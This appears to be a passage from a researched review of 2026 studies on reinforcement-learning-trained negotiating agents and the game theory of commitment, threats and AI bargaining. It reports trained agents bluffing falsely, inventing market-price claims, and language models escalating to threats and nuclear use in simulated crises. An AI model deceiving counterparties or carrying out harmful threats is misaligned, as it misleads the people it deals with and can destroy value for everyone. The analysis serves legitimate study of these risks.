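In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer built on Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The buyer bargained over Amazon products with a seller running on a copy of the same model without this training. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller making that mistake.

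The buyer's reward for a deal within its budget was its share of the surplus, so buying the bicycle for $70 would earn 0.75. The buyer earned zero if the talks ended without a deal, but an offer above its budget ended them immediately with a reward of −1.

In each round of training, or iteration, the buyer negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. The training method compares the eight attempts at each product and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. Suppose the buyer opens at $30 in four attempts to buy the bicycle. Two end in a sale at $64, which earns 0.9, and two end in refusal, which earns nothing, so the average is 0.45. In the other four attempts it opens at $70 and always buys at $85, which earns 0.375. Training will make the $30 opening more common, even though half of those negotiations fail.

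### Four phases

Before training, the buyer made opening offers close to its budget. In the first 12 iterations, it learned to open much lower and almost stopped making offers above its budget.

Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer's opening offers became so low that sellers often walked away. The deal rate fell to its lowest point, but the average reward stayed flat because a few very cheap purchases made up for the failures. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer opened a little higher and more deals closed. Its opening offers then became harsher again, but the deal rate held at about 90% and the talks grew longer.

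The deadlock was temporary because it cost the buyer money. By the end of training, the buyer was closing as many deals as GPT-5.4 and keeping almost twice as much of the surplus:

| Buyer | Deal rate | Surplus share in completed deals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.40 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | 23.9% | 0.01 |

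Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. In one example, the buyer could pay up to $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then said that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30. With the last offer it said "I can go no higher", although it could have gone $26 higher, and the seller accepted. Nobody had instructed the buyer to bluff, but its reward depended only on the price, and pretending to be stubborn lowered the price.

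But the example is weak evidence of persuasion, because the seller said in its first reply that it could not go below $30. The buyer also practised against the same model throughout, so it may have learned how much that model concedes rather than how to argue. A test with the messages removed, like the one Liang and Xu ran on supply contracts, could show which the buyer learned.

### A stronger seller and a stubborn one

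Against a seller that ran on GPT-5.4, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of negotiations, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4%. How much each buyer earned is less clear, because the paper and its appendix give the same figure for a buyer's average reward as for its surplus share in completed deals. That figure is 0.408 for the trained buyer and 0.182 for the GPT-5.4 buyer. But the trained buyer earned nothing in a quarter of its negotiations, so its average reward must be lower than its share in completed deals.

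The trained buyer's average reward was either 0.408, which implies a share of about 54% in completed deals, or about 0.31, if 0.408 is the share in completed deals. Both are higher than the GPT-5.4 buyer's average reward of 0.17 or 0.18.

On a $40 surplus, replacing the GPT-5.4 buyer with the trained one would earn the buyer $5.60 to $9 more on average and cost the seller $12 to $16. The difference, about $6.60, is lost when negotiations fail. The reward encourages the buyer to risk failed deals for a larger share because, apart from penalties, it equals the buyer's deal rate times its share and doesn't include the seller's losses. Losing 10% of its deals therefore raises the buyer's reward if its share in the others rises by more than 11%.

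Liu and colleagues also told the original seller model to refuse almost every offer. Against this seller, the trained buyer closed 40.0% of negotiations, with an average reward of only 0.117. The GPT-5.4 buyer closed 6.6%, with an average reward of −0.001 according to the main text and 0.026 according to the appendix.

These results also indicate how much the seller gained by being stubborn. The table gives the seller's approximate average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. The ranges cover both readings of the published figures.

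| Seller | Against the trained buyer | Against the GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 15% | 52% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B, told to be unyielding | 27–35% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34–44% | 73–75% |

Being stubborn roughly doubled the seller's earnings against the trained buyer but reduced them to almost nothing against GPT-5.4. Training had rewarded the buyer for any deal within its budget, however poor, which may be why it so often reached a deal when GPT-5.4 did not. Buyers trained for profit could therefore make it worthwhile for sellers to refuse to concede, even when most of the resulting negotiations fail. But the GPT-5.4 seller did better than the stubborn one against both buyers, so a seller would gain more from negotiating skill than from stubbornness.

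### What a failed deal should cost

The natural reward for a failed negotiation is zero, since the principal gains nothing from it, but a trainer can choose another number. Suppose the buyer makes a single offer that would give it a share x of the surplus, and the seller accepts with probability 1 − x. If a refusal earns zero, the average reward is x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one half. Training therefore leads the buyer to demand half the surplus, and half of its offers fail.

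If each refusal instead reduces the buyer's reward by k, the average reward is x(1 − x) − kx, which is largest at x = (1 − k)/2. With a penalty of 0.2, the buyer demands 40% and the seller accepts 60% of the time, up from 50% without the penalty. The principal's average share falls only from 25% to 24%.

All the 2026 training studies that report their price rewards give a failed negotiation a reward of zero, so that choice alone can't explain why their results differ. The rest of the reward matters, as do the model's behaviour before training and the opponent it trains against.

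### When reinforcement learning undoes imitation

Bergemann and colleagues first trained two smaller Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, bargaining with itself. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning in negotiations against GPT-4.1. Each cell below shows the result against GPT-4.1 before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the surplus share.

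| Trained model | Deal rate | Surplus share in completed deals | Average share, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms. Their surplus shares rose sharply, but three of the four reached fewer deals, and the 14B seller closed less than half. The 8B buyer was the exception, probably because it was very weak at first and learned from the transcripts to negotiate coherently. The models also kept their higher shares against o3-mini, an OpenAI model that neither Qwen model had practised against.

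Reinforcement learning then reversed almost all of this. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the part of the reward that measured surplus. It was positive for a good deal and zero for walking away, so training favoured closing deals. This explanation is incomplete, because the 30-billion-parameter buyer also received zero for walking away, yet it ended with 84% of the surplus. Reinforcement learning also lowered the average share in three of the four rows, even with failures counted as zero, so the models got worse at what this part of the reward measured.

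The other parts of the reward may be responsible. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for issuing valid commands and making consistent offers, but at most 1 point for surplus. Quick, easy deals leave fewer chances to make a mistake with a command or an offer. Or the training may have worked badly, since this was a pilot study and most results were within two percentage points of those of the untrained models.

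The reward also gave a seller zero for surplus whether it walked away or sold at a loss. When no price suited both sides, the 8B seller initially sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 4.0% of the time. Imitation reduced this to 0.5%, but reinforcement learning raised it back to 4.0%, and the rate against o3-mini was then 6.5%. The explicit penalty of −1 worked much better for the larger buyer, which made offers above its budget in 10.4% of test negotiations before training and 0.1% afterwards.

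### More deals in one game, fewer in another

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation. Their method, SocialRL, rewards only the final outcome. Its effect on the deal rate depended on the kind of negotiation.

In Deal-or-No-Deal, two agents divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. Negotiations failed 4.5% of the time with a version trained by imitation, and 0.5% of the time after reinforcement learning. The untrained model often gave away its most valuable items after a refusal, or repeated nearly the same proposal until the other side left. The trained model more often kept the items it valued and made a counteroffer. This works in the game because each side can give up things it hardly wants, so one side can get a better deal without making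 the other's worse.

In the Calendar game, an agent arranges a meeting for a principal whose preferred times differ from the other person's. Agents scheduled a meeting in 92% of games before training for profit and 74% after it. The 92% figure comes from a model that had trained on another game, used as a stand-in for an untrained one. The meetings that took place after training suited the principal better. The share of games that ended with the principal's favourite available time rose from 16% to 38%.

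The reward explains much of this. It was 1 for the best time that both people had free, and 0 for either the worst such time or no meeting. The agent therefore lost nothing by refusing the worst time, although a real principal might prefer an inconvenient meeting to none. The other person's wish to meet didn't count.

In a game based on Craigslist advertisements, the trained buyer learned to anchor with a low opening offer rather than commit to a price. It opened much lower than the untrained buyer and then conceded more. For an item listed at $275 with a target price of $209, the untrained buyer's average offers would correspond to an opening of $212 and a fourth offer of $239, while the trained buyer's would start at $111 and reach $210.

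Its language suggested otherwise, as phrases such as "final offer" and "firm" rose from 3% of messages to 23% in the Craigslist game, and from 2% to 43% in a job negotiation. In Deal-or-No-Deal, where failures almost disappeared, the phrases stayed at 2%. A counterpart who meets many agents like the Craigslist buyer will learn to ignore these phrases, even when an agent really can't change its offer.

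Some of the buyer's arguments were also false. After imitation, it referred to market prices or comparable items in 29.6% of its messages, up from 3.7%, although the game provided no such information. Hua and colleagues consider these inventions a limitation of the training. A reward based only on the outcome doesn't discourage them if they lower the price.

Training on one game also affected the model's scores in others. Training on Marketplace, another game about price, raised its Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50 but lowered its score in the five-issue job negotiation from 0.48 to 0.37. A company that trains an agent to haggle over prices may therefore get worse results when it uses the same agent to negotiate contracts with several terms.

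### When the other side has trained too

In July 2026, much of the team behind the 30-billion-parameter buyer published *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a seller learned to bargain with copies of that trained buyer. The seller had one item, three possible buyers and seven messages in total. Its reward was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, up to a maximum of 1. No deal earned zero, and an offer below cost earned −1.

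An untrained seller closed 35.5% of these negotiations and, in completed deals, captured 4.8% of the gap between cost and list price. Training raised these figures to 82.8% and 70.0%. Deals became more common even though both sides were now trained and bargained hard. The seller first learned not to sell below cost, then to close deals, and finally to hold out for high prices.

Part of the trained seller's profit came from finding the buyer with the highest limit. It sold to that buyer in 99.5% of its sales, compared with 57.1% for the untrained seller and 38.2% for GPT-5.1. Selling to the person who values an item most creates more surplus, so this part of the gain didn't come at a buyer's expense. But the seller also pressed buyers for higher prices. In one example, it told two buyers it couldn't go below the list price of $34.99, then accepted $32.50 for an item that had cost it $18.75.

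Liu and colleagues then tested the trained seller against five buyers from different stages of training, which had less predictable budgets and could choose their own opening offers. The seller's deal rate fell to 70.7%, while GPT-5.1 with high reasoning closed 95.1%, and ten of the twelve other models closed more deals than it did. The trained seller still earned the highest average reward, 0.54 compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1.

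Against unfamiliar opponents, the trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75% and the trained seller's from 83% to 71%. A likely reason is that training fits an agent's demands to the limits of the opponent it practises with, and those demands can be too high for another opponent. Similarly, Stastny and colleagues' small networks often failed to cooperate with partners from other training runs.

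All these opponents were frozen, meaning they kept the same strategy however badly they did. An opponent that can't learn is in effect committed to its strategy, so the agent in training has to adapt to it. When the first buyer's opening offers became too low, the seller kept refusing and the buyer raised them. If the seller had also been learning, it would have earned nothing by refusing and a small profit by conceding, so it might have learned to concede. The buyer would then have had no reason to raise its offers. The side that adapts faster could end up with the smaller share, which would give companies a reason to update their agents slowly.

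That is an inference from how the training works, not an observed result. Bergemann and colleagues used a fixed opponent partly because two agents that adapt to each other can settle into degenerate strategies. Liu and colleagues leave joint training to future work and ask whether buyers and sellers would reach a stable balance or fall into cycles of extreme opening demands.

### Which agents would spread

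Toughness could also spread without joint training, if principals copy the agents that earn the most. A small model shows how far this might go. It reuses Chatterjee and Samuelson's market, in which true limits are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and agents trade at the midpoint of the limits they act on, but it gives each agent a toughness t. A buyer's agent acts as if its principal's limit were t dollars lower, and a seller's agent acts as if it were t dollars higher.

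If everyone has the same toughness t, measured in units of $100, a deal needs a surplus of at least 2t, which occurs in (1 − 2t)²/2 of all meetings. A buyer whose agent is tougher by a small amount d pays d/2 less in each deal. But the buyer loses the deals with a surplus just above 2t, which make up d(1 − 2t) of all meetings and were worth t each.

The gain and the loss balance when (1 − 2t)/4 = t, so t is 1/6, or $16.67. Below that level tougher agents earn more and spread, and above it softer ones do, so in this model selection settles there, well short of the point where nobody trades. At the balance point, 56% of worthwhile deals fail, and each side gains $6.17 per meeting on average instead of the $8.33 it would get if all agents acted on the true limits.

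Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev argued more generally in 2004 that evolution can favour moderate toughness in bargaining. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that the outcome of such selection depends on whether players can observe each other's preferences. If they can, and any preferences can arise, only efficient outcomes are stable. This is because agents that cooperate with their own kind, and treat everyone else as the existing population does, can take over an inefficient population.

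When preferences are hidden, an outcome is stable as long as nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and it can still waste a lot of surplus. AI agents normally keep their instructions private, so today's markets are closer to this case.

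## Deadlock, threats and escalation between committed agents

Tough agents can waste a surplus by parting without a deal, or by agreeing only after a delay that uses up much of the gain. One of them may also carry out a harmful threat because backing down would make its next threat less believable. This harm can leave people worse off than if their agents had never met.

### How a threat differs from an ultimatum

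If the bicycle's seller refuses an ultimatum, she still has a bicycle worth $60 to her, so an ultimatum alone can't make her accept less than $60. At most, it can win the buyer the whole surplus from the sale. A threat can win the buyer more because it worsens the seller's disagreement point. Suppose the buyer's agent can post a damaging review that would cost the seller $30 in other sales and take the buyer effort worth $2. If the seller believes that refusing will lead to the review, she will accept any price above $30.

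*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's bargaining theory to cover threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and those choices set the disagreement point from which the two divide the gains. With the buyer's threatened review, a breakdown would leave the seller at −$30 and the buyer at −$2, so a sale is worth $72 more to them in total than a breakdown. If they split that equally, the seller ends up with $6 and the buyer with $34, and the price falls from $80 to $66. In general, the price moves by half the difference between the harm to the other side and the cost to the threatener. If the seller makes an equal threat, the price returns to $80, but a breakdown now costs the two of them $104 instead of $40.

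Schelling pointed out that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more than the person threatened. The driver of a new car can threaten to smash an old one because the other driver, if he believes the threat, compares only his own outcomes. To succeed, the threatener must commit first and leave the other side the last chance to prevent the damage.

Schelling separated such threats from statements about what someone would do anyway. A seller who says she will sell to the neighbour for $70 is only describing her own interests. The buyer has no such interest in posting the review, since after a refusal it would cost him $2 and gain him nothing. He therefore needs a commitment, such as an agent with fixed instructions to post it. Schelling observed that the more certain the punishment is, the less often anyone has to carry it out, and that a believable threat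 can't be too large, because a successful one is never used. That reasoning fails if the seller has already locked her own agent at $92 and can't give way:

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $80 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Sale after a war of attrition, on average | $8 | $8 | $24 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| No sale, and the buyer's agent posts the review | −$30 | −$2 | $72 |

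People can protect themselves by making a threat pointless in advance. A kidnapper, for example, can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the family. Negotiators who may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars are hard to pressure with a tariff on something else, and an agent that can only make, accept and refuse price offers is similarly protected. But Schelling warned that these defences have to be in place before the other side commits, so someone who fears a threat has as much reason to act quickly as someone who plans to make one.

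### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this hurry could be disastrous for advanced AI systems. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, for instance whether someone made refusal painful on purpose. It has five steps:

1. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it believes in, because conceding is better for it than a collision.
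2. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in and not retaliate.
3. When two such agents meet, the one that binds itself first therefore gets its way.
4. Each gains by committing early, before it has thought hard about bargaining or learned whom it will face.
5. Commitments that two agents make in ignorance of each other can be incompatible, and then neither can withdraw.

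An agent yields only to commitments it knows about, so a commitment made on Monday has no effect on an agent that commits on Tuesday without having heard of it. Learning about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage. Kokotajlo compares this to a collective action problem in which all the agents would do better if everyone took longer to think, but each does better by committing a little sooner than the rest.

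In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war. In the bicycle sale with the cautious buyer, those two rules give prices of $86.67 and $84.72, so a disagreement over $1.95 could destroy the $40 surplus and set off whatever punishments the agents had prepared. Somewhat similarly, Stastny and colleagues' small neural networks punished partners for following a different idea of fairness.

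Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may miss the danger of committing early, because they are under pressure to commit before they are wise enough to see it. Even if serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, they may be more common among AI systems. An AI system might bind itself just by changing its code, and some systems may have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo held these claims only weakly and was not certain that the problem is a big one.

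Other critics think a sensible agent would refuse to reward commitments made to exploit it. Suppose the buyer considers $80 fair, which would give the seller a gain of $20, but she has committed to $92. He could accept with a probability just under 62.5%, which would keep her average gain just under $20. A seller who foresees this has no reason to commit to $92. The policy also penalizes honest disagreement only slightly. A seller who sincerely considers $84.72 fair would be turned down about 19% of the time, whereas two rigid agents with those prices would never agree.

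This policy works well against sellers who know about it before they commit, but against one who has already committed, the buyer still loses 37.5% of his deals. The policy is also an early commitment, and a seller could bind herself to $92 in the hope that buyers will abandon it, in which case both sides could believe they are only resisting exploitation.

Whether real agents are vulnerable depends on how closely they resemble the ones in the argument. People who refuse insulting offers care about how an offer came about, so the first step doesn't describe them well. Agents trained purely for profit fit it better. The bargaining model that Liu and colleagues trained gave a stubborn seller roughly twice as much of the surplus as a flexible one, as the first step predicts.

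### Commitments that leave room for second thoughts

An agent might commit early but keep the right to revise its plan if it discovers something it had never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) applies this idea to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. She loses nothing if the other driver swerves, 1 if she alone swerves, and 10 in a crash. She commits to driving straight because the other driver will foresee this and swerve.

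Then the other driver comes straight at Alice, and it occurs to her that some drivers never swerve, whatever she does. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this and risks the crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what she should have committed to at the start, had she thought of such drivers. If the chance of meeting one was p, she would have lost 10p on average by driving straight and 1 by planning to swerve, so she swerves if p is above 10%.

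But an ordinary driver can predict this too. He drives straight just to put the idea of a reckless driver into her head, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that no general rule can always be the best plan according to the agent's improved understanding and also be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer the revisable commitment anyway. In a market, the choice would depend on how common immovable agents are. If many buyers' agents run on software that can't go above $68, a seller's agent that can reconsider its $92 will save a lot of sales, though it will sometimes be fooled by a buyer's agent that only pretends to be immovable.

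### A model without an equilibrium

The hawk-dove game in the bicycle sale assumed that principals know how common firm agents are and respond sensibly. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) drops that assumption. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, is a research organisation that studies, among other things, how to prevent conflict between AI systems. In the model, two AI agents bargain over any contested resource, such as computing power, a legal settlement, compensation for an AI system's work, or the values of a successor system that two parties train together.

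The interaction has two phases. In the first, each agent chooses a program. In the second, it uses that program to decide and state what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree, which could be leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least 50% and fights if they disagree. This agent would take everything from an opponent that always yields. It could split the resource evenly with one that also insists on 50%, but it would fight one that insists on 70%.

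Before the programs are final, each agent can do three things. It can commit, fully or in part, for example by handing its later decisions to a successor with known principles. It can open or close a channel for learning about the other agent's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

An agent that commits at once may influence the other's choice, but it has to use whatever crude commitment is available. If it prepares first, it might later be able to make a conditional commitment, or one with a procedure for renegotiation, which would cause fewer collisions. While it prepares, however, the other agent may commit to a high demand. The agent can guard against this by closing its communication channel, since the other has little reason to make a commitment that won't be seen. If both agents close their channels and one commits anyway, they are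 again committing without seeing each other's commitments.

If two agents commit to demands that add up to more than the whole, the result is conflict when at least one has a policy of fighting and deadlock when both have a policy of walking away. Both outcomes can occur without private information about what the resource is worth, since the model assumes there is none. Myerson and Satterthwaite identified a different source of failure, in which private price limits make some losses unavoidable. Here the agents fail because each commits before knowing the other's commitment and may guess wrong.

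The model is a framework without numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such conflict is. It also leaves out reputation, commitments that might not hold, and the choices of the companies that train the agents. These omissions matter a great deal in ordinary commerce, where a marketplace can ban an agent that carries out threats and a developer can train its agents not to make them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

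In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how models behave when they can make threats by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

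Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crisis games, and 76% reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Threats mostly failed, since opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

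Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the simulation's random accidents raised it to the maximum. Schelling's point that a threat is never too large if it works doesn't hold when the threat could be set off by mistake, because a large threat can then do great harm.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended scenarios and lost all four of its games against other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in all eight games and won six. A company that tests an agent without time pressure could misjudge how it will bargain on the last day of a quarter. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

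Payne also concludes that credible threats can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly and played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pairing played only one game, so the results can't separate the effect of credibility from the model's usual behavior.

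### What war games can tell us about trade

The rules of these games rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that chose the more aggressive action, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A leader who held back while the opponent pressed on would lose ground until the game ended. By contrast, a buyer and seller can both gain from a deal, and if they walk away, they usually lose only the sale. The models' refusal to concede in these games is therefore poor evidence that they would refuse to lower a price, and in most price negotiations they do lower it.

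The instructions also encouraged bravado. One leader's profile described an unpredictable man who liked dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. When a model wrote that its unpredictability was a strategic asset, it was partly playing its assigned role.

The models' ability to reason about commitments, reputation and bluffing without lessons in game theory does carry over. A principal who gives an agent the means to make a threat can't count on it to overlook that option.

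*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of decisions. GPT-5.1 wrote its 1,535 scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, and each has the structure of a simple two-player game. Fifteen models made a single choice in each role without talking to the other side, which was usually a copy of the same model. They missed the outcome with the largest total benefit in 39% of cases.

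In the 379 scenarios based on Chicken, both sides yielded 77% of the time. GPT-5.2 reached the best joint outcome in 91% of these scenarios, though it had used nuclear weapons in all its deadline games in Payne's study. This is probably because yielding in Chicken is much less bad than crashing, whereas yielding in the crisis games led to defeat. Most bargaining over prices is more like Chicken than like the crisis games.

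The restraint weakened in a further test with six models, in which Cobben and colleagues added messages or binding contracts to the scenarios. When a model read that the other party would swerve, it often drove straight on. Both sides received this assurance, so crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The test probably exaggerates the danger of contracts, because a real contract would bind an identifiable party, but it shows that agents can collide when each is confident that the other will give way.

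Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of best joint outcomes by an average of 10.6 percentage points in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does). A commercial agent usually works from numbers such as a price limit and a profit formula, so the results from stories without explicit payoffs may overstate how cooperative it would be.

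### Scale in ordinary markets

A company can run thousands of copies of one agent, and their mistakes are correlated. Suppose 1,000 negotiations a day each have an independent 36% chance of deadlock. On almost any day, between 330 and 390 of them will fail, and a company can plan for that. But if an update makes every agent on both sides firm at once, all 1,000 will fail, and a factory may be left without a contract with any supplier. This is a calculation, and no study has yet observed such a failure in a market.

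In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, pairs of different models scored six points lower on average than pairs of copies, mostly because the more cooperative models were paired with less cooperative ones. The available evidence therefore doesn't suggest that copies are worse partners in general. Copies are at risk when the same cue makes both of them firm, as the assurances did in Chicken.

Running many negotiations at once makes refusal more attractive. Suppose a seller of many bicycles can save a sale by cutting her price from $92 to $80, which earns her $20. If two other buyers who would have paid $92 hear of it and also get $80, she loses $24. She does better to refuse, although a seller with a single bicycle would not. Claude used a similar argument in one of Payne's games, where it escalated because backing down would show every rival that pressure works. There is no comparable evidence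 from agents that trade goods. A large market also gives the buyer other sellers to turn to, which limits what a stubborn seller can gain.

The evidence so far is that replacing a person with a model reduces deadlock, at least when nobody has told the model to be immovable. People can walk out in anger, and in the Osaka experiment, negotiations between two people failed far more often than those that involved GPT-5.4. However, long negotiations between people often end because someone is tired or wants to go home, and software has neither reason to give way. The theory of the war of attrition predicts that both sides will hold out for longer when delay is easier to bear.

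Automation could also make threats more credible by making them cheaper to carry out. A buyer might hesitate to write a damaging review that takes $2 worth of effort, but an agent can write a thousand of them for almost nothing. The experiments on price negotiation provide little evidence about this risk because their agents could do nothing worse to each other than leave.

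## Designs that keep deals possible without rewarding ultimatums

An agent that gives in to every firm demand encourages more of them, but one that never gives in loses the sale whenever the other side can't back down. Several designs are meant to avoid both problems. A principal can build some of them into its agent without anyone else's cooperation, while others need the other side's consent or a marketplace that enforces them.

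### Refusing just often enough

An agent can make an unfair demand unprofitable by accepting it only some of the time, as the buyer's agent could with the seller's locked price of $92. If the agent considers F dollars fair for the other side, it accepts a larger demand of D dollars with a probability slightly below F/D. For example, if the buyer considers $20 fair and accepts a demand for $32 with a probability of 0.6, the seller gains only $19.20 on average. The agent rejects larger demands more often, so the other side gains less on average by asking for more than F dollars than by asking for F.

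Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) presents an earlier form of the idea, without the probabilities. Suppose the fair deal gives each side 12 points and no deal gives each 8. An agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 points and its opponent 14, because an agent known to accept such deals will be offered nothing better. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for its opponent, since the opponent then loses a point by insisting on an unequal split. When the two sides are negotiating only a price, they have no convenient way to shrink the total like this, but random refusal has the same effect.

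Honest disagreement makes more deals fail the further apart the two ideas of fairness are. In the sale to the cautious buyer, the seller may sincerely believe in Nash's rule, which gives her a gain of $26.67, while the buyer believes in equal gains. His agent accepts her price just under 75% of the time. If he offers $80, her agent accepts just under two thirds of the time, because he would gain more than the $13.33 that Nash's rule gives him. So a quarter to a third of these sales fail even though each side asks only for what it considers fair.

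A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. The seller would get $20 and the buyer $13.33, so only $6.67 would be lost. However, the seller would get $20 whatever she claimed the buyer deserved, so she could reduce his share, or threaten to, without losing anything herself. For that reason, another commenter preferred to make every such claim cost the claimant something.

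Like an agent with a fixed minimum, the buyer's agent can't tell a greedy seller from one whose limit really is $90, and the honest seller can't easily prove her limit. So when she asks for $92, the agent will also refuse her 40% of the time.

The buyer also can't easily prove that his agent follows the policy. Once a seller has locked her price at $92, his agent earns $4.80 on average by following the policy and $8 by accepting. He would therefore like sellers to believe in the policy while his agent accepts everything. A record of 100 past negotiations is too short to show that the agent follows the policy exactly. An agent that accepts 60% of such demands will usually have accepted between 50 and 70 of them, but so will many agents that accept 65%, a rate high enough to make a demand of $32 profitable. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 1,500 negotiations. A marketplace could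 instead publish the rule and draw the random numbers itself.

Even a proven policy may not deter anyone. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that it works only if nearly all agents adopt it, or if the other agents choose their demands in response to it. Otherwise, the two negotiating agents are back in a commitment race.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

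Two agents could instead make their commitments conditional on each other's. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can commit to cooperate only if the other makes the same commitment, which gives the other a reason to make it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each principal submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Adam Kalai and three co-authors proved a related result for conditional commitments in 2010.

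For the bicycle, both principals could submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, trade at $80. Otherwise, refuse." Neither gains by changing their program, because the other program would then refuse, so the $80 sale is an equilibrium. But a sale at $99 is also an equilibrium under the same kind of program, since a buyer who edited it would lose his $1 gain. So is a program that trades at $80 only if a coin lands heads, even though it wastes half the surplus on average.

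Game theorists call such results folk theorems. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) summarises them as showing that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what that side could guarantee itself. For the bicycle, these outcomes include no sale and every price from $60 to $100. The programs can enforce a good deal once the two sides have chosen it, but they don't help the sides choose it. If each side expects the other to yield, both will turn down even a fair coin toss, because each thinks it would do better without one.

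Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since one extra space would prevent the sale. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with logical proof. Its programs can cooperate with programs written differently but never cooperate with one that defects. The proof method suits short formal programs, so an AI agent's conditional commitment would have to be written into the ordinary software around its language model.

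A principal might try a milder commitment, such as a demand for 60% of the surplus with a clause that cancels it if the other side has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that if the other side can read the clause, it can make a high demand and wait for the clause to cancel the 60% demand. Each principal may then prefer a commitment without the clause.

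In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and colleagues had agents learn to use a simpler device. In each round, every agent proposes its own next action, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to them. The device carries out the proposals if all the agents commit; otherwise, each is free to take any action. Agents don't have to reveal their code, and none can use the device to make a one-sided ultimatum, because a proposal binds no one until everyone commits.

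Each agent learned by reinforcement learning to maximize its own reward. The training method also accounted for how one agent's proposal changes the others' willingness to commit, which ordinary methods treat as part of the environment. In several games where self-interest works against cooperation, these agents learned faster and earned more reward than agents that learned independently, agents that could sign contracts to pay each other, and agents with a mediator.

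These games differ from a sale because a buyer and a seller disagree about which deal to sign. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only lack a way to bind themselves. A seller's agent could learn to propose $99 every time and decline everything else, and the experiments don't test whether buyers' agents would learn to resist.

### Making a failed threat harmless

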